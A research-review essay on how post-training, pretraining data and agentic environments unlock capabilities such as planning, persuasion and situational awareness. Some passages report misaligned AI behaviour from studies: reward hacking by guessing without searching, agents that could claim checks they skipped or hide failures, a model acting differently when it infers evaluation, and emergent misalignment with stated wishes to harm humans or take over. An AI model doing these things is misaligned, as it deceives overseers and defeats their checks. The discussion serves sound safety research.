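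The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then stopped improving, while the model trained with reinforcement learning kept improving. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also makes patterns less likely if they are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. In these runs, training quickly strengthened what the model could already do but took much longer to build the merged steps. If larger models behave similarly, a single period of training could advance some abilities much more than others.

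The harder problems were hard because the model's output was limited. With more room, the pretrained model might have solved some of them in the ordinary way, so the experiment shows that training built shorter procedures, not that it made a new kind of problem solvable. The shortcuts also appeared readily only if the pretraining data included sustained runs of reductions. A similar share of reductions scattered through the data did not have the same effect.

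Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main result by training Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the output limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. The researchers also checked 9 circuits for a simplification that training had never required, and the model applied it correctly on 7 of them.

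Other experiments found that models can master component skills without learning to combine them well. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on tasks that combine simple skills. Some versions performed every component reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution that the training could reward. A modest amount of teaching on the combined task was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for operations on data structures such as heaps and search trees. Models that practised the operations separately did not learn to combine them well enough.

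Solutions to Wang and colleagues' longer problems may have been easier to assemble because the problems chain the same kind of operation, so the model does not have to decide which skill comes next. When that decision is the hard part, developers may need to start with easier combinations of skills. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that when none of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards.

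### What "latent" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different starting points. Qu separates two measurements that lead to different predictions. One is whether a model ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, and the other is whether it can carry out each part separately.

| Parts of the skill | Complete solutions | What reinforcement learning can do |
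|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Appear in some attempts | Make success frequent |
| Reliable | Almost never appear | Sometimes combine the parts, often only after examples or easier tasks |
| Missing or unreliable | Almost never appear | Little, until other training supplies the parts |

An ability in the first row is fully latent, while an ability in the second row has only latent ingredients, and how long it takes to appear depends on whether someone finds a way to combine them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the name of the training method is not enough to determine which case applies. According to the paper, reinforcement learning creates abilities when rewards are combined with search, interaction or new information.

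Even in the first row, a model can have an ability that some people can't use. Suppose it finds a working solution in 2% of its attempts. Someone who can test solutions automatically will almost certainly get one from 256 attempts, but without a test they couldn't tell which five or so of the answers were correct. Automatic testing is possible for a program that must pass a set of tests, but usually not for advice on a one-off decision. The date an ability becomes usable therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and training that raises the success rate from 2% to 60% matters much more where nobody can check the answers.

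### From mathematics to planning and social skill

Planning is the capability closest to what these experiments tested, because it also depends on getting many steps right, but choosing the steps is a separate problem. Qu describes earlier work by Qin and colleagues, who divided mathematical problem-solving into planning, execution and verification. They found that reinforcement learning mainly made models better at executing solutions to problems they already knew how to solve, while weak planning still limited them on less familiar ones. If gains are this uneven within mathematics, there is little reason to assume they will spread evenly to other fields. Real-world agents can also notice and repair errors, which most of these experiments did not test.

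Pass@k is nearly useless for measuring situational awareness because it can't distinguish a model with a weak ability to recognise tests from one with none. If the question is whether a conversation is a test or real use, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in seven attempts more than 99% of the time.

Persuasion differs from mathematics even more. No program can verify that an argument has changed someone's mind, so developers must rely on people's reactions or on a model that predicts them, and both can reward the wrong thing. A persuader also can't make 256 independent attempts on the same voter, because the voter will remember the earlier ones. A model that writes an excellent argument 2% of the time is therefore persuasive only if something selects that argument before anyone reads it. RLVR on mathematics might still help by teaching a model to check and revise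 its drafts, but none of these experiments measured that.

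## Experiments that change the pretraining data: does pretraining fix the order of unlocking?

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already sometimes does, so what developers can unlock must depend on pretraining. One claim about this dependence, the ceiling claim, is that post-training can unlock an ability only if pretraining supplied its ingredients. A separate claim, the order claim, is that pretraining also determines which abilities developers can unlock first.

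The ceiling claim would be false if a model mastered a subject through post-training even though neither its pretraining data nor its post-training data covered that subject. The post-training data must lack the subject too, because fine-tuning on medical textbooks teaches medicine in much the same way as pretraining on them. The order claim would be false if changing the training recipe reversed the order in which two abilities became usable.

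Pretraining could set a ceiling on what post-training can unlock without fixing the order in which abilities appear. If pretraining has provided what both planning and persuasion require, a developer may be able to train either one first. A fixed order would still allow compression, with abilities appearing closer together, but one ability could not overtake another.

### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

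Outside researchers rarely know what data a commercial base model was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models (100 million parameters) entirely on invented arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a graph that shows which quantities depend on which others. The number of operations in the graph sets the difficulty, and a template turns the graph into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A program checked each solution against the graph and accepted it only if every step and the final answer were correct.

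In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. But when the team trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on longer problems. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training problems must be difficult for the model but not out of its reach.

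The second experiment tested how much a model must already know about a new setting to transfer its skills there. Pretraining covered one kind of story thoroughly, with problems of up to 20 operations, but included only the simplest, two-operation problems from another kind. The team varied the share of these simple problems in the pretraining data, then applied reinforcement learning to both kinds of story equally, at every level of difficulty. The model failed to transfer its skills when the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the new setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

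This is good evidence for the ceiling claim. Reinforcement learning included plenty of problems from the second setting, but it scores only the model's own attempts and never shows it a solution. However, the experiment does not show whether a model needs a certain share of such data in pretraining or a certain amount. For this model, 1% of the pretraining data is about 100 million tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would be 100 billion, a thousand times more.

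In the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The team counted six attempts at each reinforcement learning problem, so one problem took about as much computation as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. On the hardest problems, with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. The best split for these problems was a short mid-training stage, with most of the computation left for reinforcement learning. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, using most of the computation for mid-training worked better.

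Developers can therefore supply missing ingredients without repeating pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point to a similar result in larger models. Llama models usually improve less from reinforcement learning than Qwen models, but Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning data nearly caught up.

The evidence on agents is more limited. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that mid-training gave a model a lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The lead remained after 20 steps of reinforcement learning, but the run was too short to show whether mid-training increases what reinforcement learning adds. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applied identical reinforcement learning to different starting models in three simulated environments. Models that had first learned from their own experience finished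 ahead of models that had only imitated experts. During training, the gap grew in some environments and narrowed in others but never reversed.

### Unlocking skills before pretraining ends

Developers normally start reinforcement learning after pretraining ends. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied it to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in a 50-billion-token pretraining run. On the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the run, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. It could therefore unlock an ability that looked almost absent at that early stage, although some repeat runs on the early copies did not improve at all and the pretraining data was unusually rich in mathematics.

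Reinforcement learning helped less on competition mathematics. A model four times larger scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it than the smaller one. Training on an extra 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gain much larger. In terms of the threshold model, the size of a jump depends on how well pretraining covered the subject, so the same method is likely to give uneven gains unless developers add data for every ability.

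Bansal and colleagues also tested the models on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed these scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. In this small model, a large improvement in one ability did not improve the others.

Training a model on other data before ordinary pretraining can also affect its skills. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained a model on formal logical derivations first and then on natural language. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was only about 1% lower than that of a model trained on language alone, but it averaged 87.4% on 17 skill tasks, compared with 77.3% for the language-only model. Another kind of symbolic training reduced perplexity nearly as much but didn't improve task scores. Two models can therefore be almost equally good at predicting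 text but differ considerably in their skills. This is a problem for any forecast that uses pretraining compute alone to predict when abilities will appear.

### Removing a subject from the data

Other researchers have removed a subject from pretraining and then measured how easily a model can recover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9% from the final stage. The filtered models scored at chance on one of two tests of the removed knowledge, and the team saw no loss on unrelated benchmarks.

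The team compared these models with ordinary ones that had received a post-training safeguard meant to suppress the same knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models. We would expect this result if the safeguard only hides the knowledge, while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

Fine-tuning on relevant scientific text was also slow to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report substantial resistance to fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. But 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the model's pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of this length would cost less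 than $100 in computation. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power.

Both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. A search tool could therefore restore some of the lost performance without further training, though finding an answer in a passage requires much less than expertise in the subject.

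Later studies used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. When they filtered whole documents, the compute gap was about 30-fold. If pretraining compute grew fivefold a year, as in the theory section's invented example, a 7,000-fold gap would delay an ability by about five and a half years. Rathi and Radford found only a slight loss in biology, the closest subject to medicine, and no noticeable loss in others.

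A little fine-tuning can undo much of this delay. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how many tokens of medical research text a filtered model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested a stronger method that combines document filtering with active suppression, in which every 50 ordinary pretraining steps are followed by one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

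| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 160,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 180,000 tokens | 470,000 tokens |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 180,000 tokens | 1,580,000 tokens |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens | 2,090,000 tokens |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone. But that model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, so even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that. The table probably understates how hard recovery is, because it measures how well the models predict research papers rather than how well they answer medical questions. After a longer fine-tuning run, the suppressed models still did worse on medical question sets than models trained with document filtering alone.

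Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from pretraining made the models worse on those proteins, and larger models lost more performance. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of that performance and cost up to about $80 in computing time for the largest model.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning could not make up for what was missing from pretraining, but a comparatively small amount of the right text can supply it afterward. The ceiling therefore limits what developers can unlock without new information, and it rises quickly once they have that information.

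### The order in which skills appear

In ordinary pretraining, models seem to learn simple skills in a fairly regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested saved copies of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and writing it in capital letters. The team recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

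Copying text came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step problems. The team compared the order in each pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average over 45 pairs was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Two models from the same developer, one trained mostly on code and the other mostly on ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87.

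This agreement is weaker evidence about situational awareness, planning and persuasion than it seems. The 91 tasks range from copying a word to solving a multi-step problem, so the correlation across them can be high even if many neighbouring tasks swap places. With only three abilities, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The agreement also dropped substantially when the team used a relative threshold, such as a given fraction of each model's best score. In 22 of 76 cases, a combined task passed the threshold before at least one of the skills it was built from.

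An ability may also form before tests with ordinary prompts can detect it. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using generative models trained on artificial data. At certain points in training, they could make a model manipulate a concept by intervening in its internal activity, although simple prompts still failed. The order in which the models learned concepts also depended on how strongly the data signalled each one.

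Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a similar delay. They fine-tuned language models on a task where the models still guessed at random, and the ability appeared in less capable models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times more compute would show the ability without fine-tuning.

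### Whether later training can change the order

These results contradict a strict version of the order claim. Filtering can hold back medicine while neighbouring subjects develop nearly on time, so an ability that would normally appear a little after medicine can appear before it. Extra mathematical text increases what reinforcement learning can unlock in mathematics, and fine-tuning on one task makes that ability appear earlier. None of these experiments timed two abilities under two training recipes and found that their order reversed. But they shifted single abilities by large amounts, and the order could stay fixed only if the others shifted too.

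If one ability depends on another, as long-running persuasion depends on planning, no training recipe can reverse their order. Otherwise, developers have a lot of control over the order. For example, they can train on long software tasks to make planning usable sooner, or train for persuasion directly. The order in which skills appear during pretraining therefore only weakly predicts the order in which post-training will make them usable.

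### Which dangerous capabilities the experiments covered

The filtering experiments that come closest to testing a dangerous capability concern biological knowledge and protein modelling. None of the experiments described here measured persuasion, situational awareness or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The closest tests of planning are multi-step arithmetic and the simulated environments for agents, but neither tests whether a model can revise a long plan after something goes wrong.

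In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI systems from one model's pretraining data and added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to another's. They asked these models and an ordinary one to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31% and the model with added documents 9%. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose it 34% of the time and the model with added documents 9%.

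These figures measure how models tend to behave, not what they know about their situation. A model could choose well because it recognises a test, or choose badly without realising it is in one. But the same models would suit an experiment on situational awareness, in which researchers check whether the filtered model is worse at telling tests from real use.

Filtering may also remove broad skills less effectively than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity. Persuasion and planning are more like the second group, because ordinary text is full of arguments, advertisements, negotiations and plans. A developer could hardly remove them all without ruining the model, so every large base model probably has the ingredients of both skills. Pretraining often supplies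 only part of situational awareness. It can teach a model how developers usually test AI systems, but often not the model's own name or release date, which may not be in any document yet. A line in the prompt can supply those facts immediately, just as a passage supplied the missing biology.

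## What agentic training environments teach together

Even if a base model has the ingredients of both planning and persuasion, the rewards in later training partly determine which becomes usable first. In agentic reinforcement learning, a model acts in a simulated environment over many steps and is rewarded based on how well it does the task. One task can require several skills, so training on it may improve them together.

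### One episode from start to finish

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 3,300 environments from mathematical problems they had already solved. In one type, the agent manages a business's stock over several periods and tries to make as much money as possible. It has at least ten tools for looking up information and placing orders. It can see prices, current stock and a forecast, but not the table of actual demand. All products share one storage space, and ordering several at once saves on fees.

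In an invented example of an episode, the agent looks up the forecast for printer paper, which uses one of its limited turns, and gets a figure of 40 boxes. It orders 60 to be safe. In the next period, customers want far more toner than usual, but the extra paper is taking up the space needed to stock it. The agent permanently loses those sales.

At the end, a program calculates the reward:

reward = (agent's profit − default profit) / (best possible profit − default profit)

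The default profit is what a simple fixed policy would earn. An agent that makes $850 when the default profit is $400 and the best possible profit is $1,000 gets a reward of 0.75. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

Training then works much as it does in mathematics. The model plays the same environment several times, and GRPO makes the actions in the better episodes more likely. The agent needs planning to spread orders sensibly over the periods, and tool use to choose the right call and read its result. It also needs a model of how the environment responds, for instance to foresee that today's order will fill tomorrow's space. A weakness in any of these skills can ruin the result, so the same reward favors improvement in all of them.

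Other environments have simpler checks. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete post-training recipe from Amazon that includes about 2,000 tool-use tasks. One environment simulates a music service, and one task there is to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. The agent's tool calls change the service's database. After the episode, a program inspects the database and gives a reward of 1 if the task's conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

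### Solving a problem and acting on the solution

Shen and colleagues could present the same problem in different ways because they started from the mathematics. They tested a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on five kinds of optimisation problem, before and after training.

| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Interactive, with all the figures given at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
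| Interactive, with figures the agent must find | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The starting model could solve nearly all the problems on paper, but it scored only about 0.2 when it had to act. Giving it the hidden figures barely helped, so missing information was not its main difficulty. In one task, it had a budget of 29 units for seven periods, spent 27 of them in the first three, and scored 0. The trained model planned all seven periods before spending anything and scored 1. In another task, the starting model looked at only four of eight items before committing.

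This is close to what an elicitation jump should look like. The model already had the mathematical skill, and training on three kinds of problem let it use that skill in a changing environment. The trained model's token choices also stayed fairly close to the original model's, and Shen and colleagues consider this consistent with elicitation. However, the dispute over whether training reveals abilities or builds them applies here too.

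### What success at long tasks implies

There is also a theoretical reason to expect planning and knowledge of the environment to improve together. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent can't be good at a wide range of multi-step goals unless it has learned how its environment works.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals of up to n steps in sequence, as well as choices between such goals. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often.

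Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the agent's choices can estimate the probability of each outcome of each action. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. We let the agent choose between making the door open at most 30 times in 100 pulls and making it open more than 30 times. Its first move shows which goal it is pursuing. If we repeat this with other thresholds and its preference switches at around 30, we can infer that the lever works about 30% of the time.

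For an outcome with true probability p, the error in this estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for goals of 51 steps and 5 points for goals of 201 steps. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore have learned the environment more accurately. Rare events are an exception. For an outcome that happens 1% of the time, the maximum error at 51 steps is about 2 points, so the agent could behave as if the outcome never happened.

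Richens and colleagues also show that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such knowledge. Even if such an agent is perfect at its goals, an observer can't infer the probabilities from its choices. In this setting, then, agents need to learn how the environment works only when their goals have several steps.

The result suggests how training might unlock several capabilities at once. The proof assumes only that the agent succeeds at a small set of simple goals, and the knowledge this requires is enough in principle to plan for any other goal in the same environment. The restriction to the same environment limits what the result implies for our three capabilities, because an accurate model of a stockroom contains nothing about voters or AI developers. But if the environment includes people, an accurate model of it must also predict their behavior.

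The theorem doesn't show that any particular language model has such knowledge. A language-model agent usually sees only part of a website or a company's files, and nobody knows how often the best possible agent would succeed at most real tasks. Language models also fail completely at some goals while doing well at similar ones. Richens and colleagues tested the effect of such uneven performance in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

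### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

If agentic training teaches general skills, it should also help in environments the model has never seen. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained a large open-weight model, GLM 4.6, on a simulated support desk for a computer-parts shop. The environment has 23 tools and over 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and products. A typical task is to check whether the parts in a customer's order fit together, recommend a replacement and work out the new price. A second language model judges the final answer against criteria written by experts, and the reward is the share of criteria met.

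The table shows their results after one pass through 1,000 tasks, along with results from Rufus-Air's tool-use stage and the hidden-dynamics environments. The two τ²-Bench rows come from different test conditions, so only the changes are comparable.

| Training environment | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft | New Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Corecraft | τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
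| Corecraft | Tool Decathlon (long tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Rufus-Air tool environments | τ²-Bench Retail | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| Rufus-Air tool environments | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Hidden dynamics | TravelBench (quality of travel plans) | 0.700 | 0.794 |

Corecraft training also added 4.5 points on a test of making several tool calls at once. The gain on Tool Decathlon is more informative because that benchmark's tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The model solved 17.6% of those tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3% before training, so it became more reliable as well as more capable.

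Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to the realism of their environment, Corecraft. But they trained only one model and did not compare Corecraft with a simplified version, so they can't tell which features mattered. They also work for Surge AI, which built Corecraft.

The hidden-dynamics experiment gives a better idea of how far the gains reach, because it sorted its tests by their distance from the training problems. On the 0-to-1 reward scale, scores rose by 0.56 on new examples of the three kinds of problem used in training and by 0.63 on other kinds of optimisation problem. They rose by only 0.24 on problems with a different decision structure and by 0.16 on problems that limited what the agent could look up.

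The trained model also did much better at running a simulated online shop for 365 days. Its final balance averaged about 183,000 over five runs, compared with 54,000 for the starting model, which went bankrupt in one run. Each run took more than 1,100 turns, while episodes in the generated environments averaged about 60. However, five runs is a small sample, and several of the same researchers had designed the shop benchmark.

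Chang and colleagues saw little change outside agentic tasks. After the tool-use stage, scores rose by 3.0 points on difficult science questions and 0.5 points on competition mathematics, much less than they rose on tool use.

### When training makes other tasks worse

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found a less encouraging pattern. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one environment at a time and tested it on the others. ALFWorld contains household tasks, WebShop is a simulated online shop, Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and SciWorld is similar to ALFWorld but harder and set in a laboratory. The model had already imitated example episodes from all of them except Sokoban. The table shows success rates in per cent.

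| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each model improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in all the others. Training on household tasks nearly halved the success rate in the laboratory environment, although both involve finding and handling objects. With a different starting model, four of the six scores in environments the models weren't trained in fell, and two rose slightly.

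Training on SciWorld and Sokoban preserved other abilities best, and training on ALFWorld did worst. Liu and colleagues connect this with how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task takes. They measured information by the length of the descriptions and planning by the number of steps per episode, counting failed episodes as the maximum of 50 steps. Sokoban's descriptions averaged 3,114 characters and its episodes 44.0 steps. WebShop had similarly long descriptions but only 33.9 steps, while ALFWorld had 42.0 steps but descriptions half as long. Realism did not predict transfer, since Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did better than ALFWorld, a simulated household.

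Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. They then tested the role of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training, such as a monitor in the kitchen that displays a shopping page. For the starting model in the table, this raised total success on the other environments by 6% to 33%, depending on the training environment. In most cases it reduced the damage without removing it. The extra text may also have helped by making it harder for the model to rely on exact wording, in which case the amount of information would matter less than its variety.

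The effect of reinforcement learning on other tasks depended heavily on what the model had learned beforehand. Training on Sokoban cut success on WebShop by 56% in a model that had not first imitated WebShop episodes, but by only 11% in one that had. The same preparation made later losses worse on Sokoban, which the imitation data did not cover. Rufus-Air started its tool-use stage from a model that had already trained on millions of examples of tool use, and its tasks came from a collection of 1,000 different environments. This may help explain why its scores held up. Its model was also more than ten times larger, and no experiment here tests these explanations separately.

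"Agentic training" is too broad a category for judging when capabilities will appear. Training on a varied set of environments can improve planning and tool use across many tasks, while training on a narrow set can make one ability appear earlier and delay related ones.

### Teaching a model to predict its environment

Task reward reflects whether an episode went well, but each step also shows what an action did. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two exercises to ordinary reinforcement learning to use that information. In one, the model predicts what it will see after an action, such as opening a fridge. In the other, it sees the situation before and after an action and has to name the action. Both use episodes the model has already played, so they add almost no computing time.

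With ordinary reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 56.8% of WebShop tasks. Adding the exercises raised these rates to 77.4% and 67.0%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain on WebShop was only 2.5 points, perhaps because the larger model had already learned more about how shops work. The exercises helped most when their weight declined during training. With a constant weight, the smaller model succeeded on 62.8% of WebShop tasks.

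*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) instead trained the model on prediction before training it on tasks. The model reasoned about what would happen next and received a reward if its prediction was close in meaning to the actual outcome. The table shows average success rates in per cent. The starting model differed between the two benchmarks.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
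|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Prediction only | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

On τ²-Bench, training the agent to predict what happens next improved its performance as much as training it to complete tasks, even though the prediction stage gave no feedback on whether it had completed a task. The next observation in that benchmark is often a reply from a simulated customer, so this training partly teaches the model to anticipate people. The training method also mattered. Training the model to reproduce the exact text of the next observation, without reasoning first, reduced its success rate on ALFWorld to 2.8%.

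*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applied the idea on a much larger scale. The team trained models on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven domains, including terminals, web search, software engineering and Android phones. Doing this before agent training improved results on seven benchmarks.

If prediction exercises still help, task reward had probably not taught the model everything useful about its environment. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows larger errors in an agent's knowledge if the agent fails more often or can manage only shorter goals. The gains could also have other causes. The exercises give feedback at every step instead of once per episode, which can speed up learning, and the Qwen team notes that predicting an environment also exercises reasoning, knowledge and the handling of long texts.

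### Abilities the reward leaves out

Agentic training jointly rewards planning, using tools, gathering information and anticipating the results of actions. It seldom rewards honesty separately. Corecraft's judge scores the agent's final answer, so an agent that correctly guessed that two parts fit together could claim to have checked and receive the same reward as one that had. If a grader sees only part of an episode, an agent can get as much reward for hiding a failure as for avoiding it.

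Rufus-Air's developers ran into a milder form of this problem when they trained the model to search the web. They gave a small bonus for correctly formatted answers, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They then removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for a positive reward. But a model can still make two pointless searches and then give an answer it had memorised. The benchmarks in this section measure task success, so they don't show how often such habits lead to deception.

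These environments give little direct reward for persuasion. The agent may talk to simulated customers, but its score depends on resolving their cases, not on changing their minds. In Rufus-Air, a separate final stage rewards answers that a judge prefers. If a model from such a pipeline became more persuasive and better at planning in the same release, that might simply be because its developers ran both stages.

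Agentic environments train self-knowledge even less. An agent learns some facts about its situation, such as which tools it has and how quickly its turns run out, but no task described here requires it to know which company trained it or whether it is in a test. It could still learn these things if they help it work out what a grader will check. Otherwise, agentic training alone should improve planning faster than persuasion or situational awareness, which would widen some of the gaps between them.

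## Comparing base models with assistant-trained models: self-model, goals and knowledge of the situation

Agentic training does little to make a model learn about itself, but developers also train nearly every model they release to play an AI assistant. Playing one character in every conversation could teach a model three things at once. It could acquire a self-model, meaning a way of telling its own words and internal states from everything else it processes. It could acquire stable goals, because the character's goals stay much the same across conversations. And it could learn facts about its situation, such as that it is an AI and that a company trained it.

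Under what we can call the bundling hypothesis, one round of assistant training gives a model much of its situational awareness and the stable goals that long plans depend on.

Researchers can test the hypothesis by comparing a base model with the assistant that developers made from it. But a base model is hard to test because it continues text instead of answering, and it may well follow a question with another question. If it fails a test, the reason may simply be that it didn't treat the text as one. Many of the studies below therefore measure internal activity or next-token probabilities, or have the base model continue a story.

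### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offer an explanation of why traits might appear together. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and the model becomes more like a character who would give that answer to that request. Because some traits usually go together, evidence about one trait also changes the others.

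The same process can work with plain statements. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues later trained a model on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes about what kind of data a program expects) only during evaluations. The model then did so when it was told, or could infer, that it was in an evaluation. Developers can therefore teach a model facts about its situation without any assistant dialogues, so a model doesn't have to gain this knowledge together with the other capabilities.

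Evidence from inside the models also suggests that post-training mostly reuses what the base model already has. Sparse autoencoders built to pick out features in a base model's internal activity usually still work on its assistant version. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect a text's emotional content equally well from the activity of base and instruction-tuned models. But Marks and colleagues warn that features learned from scratch during post-training may be harder to interpret, in which case current tools would mostly find the reused ones.

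### Emergent misalignment: traits that move together

The best-studied example of a bundle is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. Afterwards, it also expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world.

Under the persona selection model, this happens because someone who secretly puts security holes in another person's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malicious characters. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of bad character, and the broad misalignment largely disappears.

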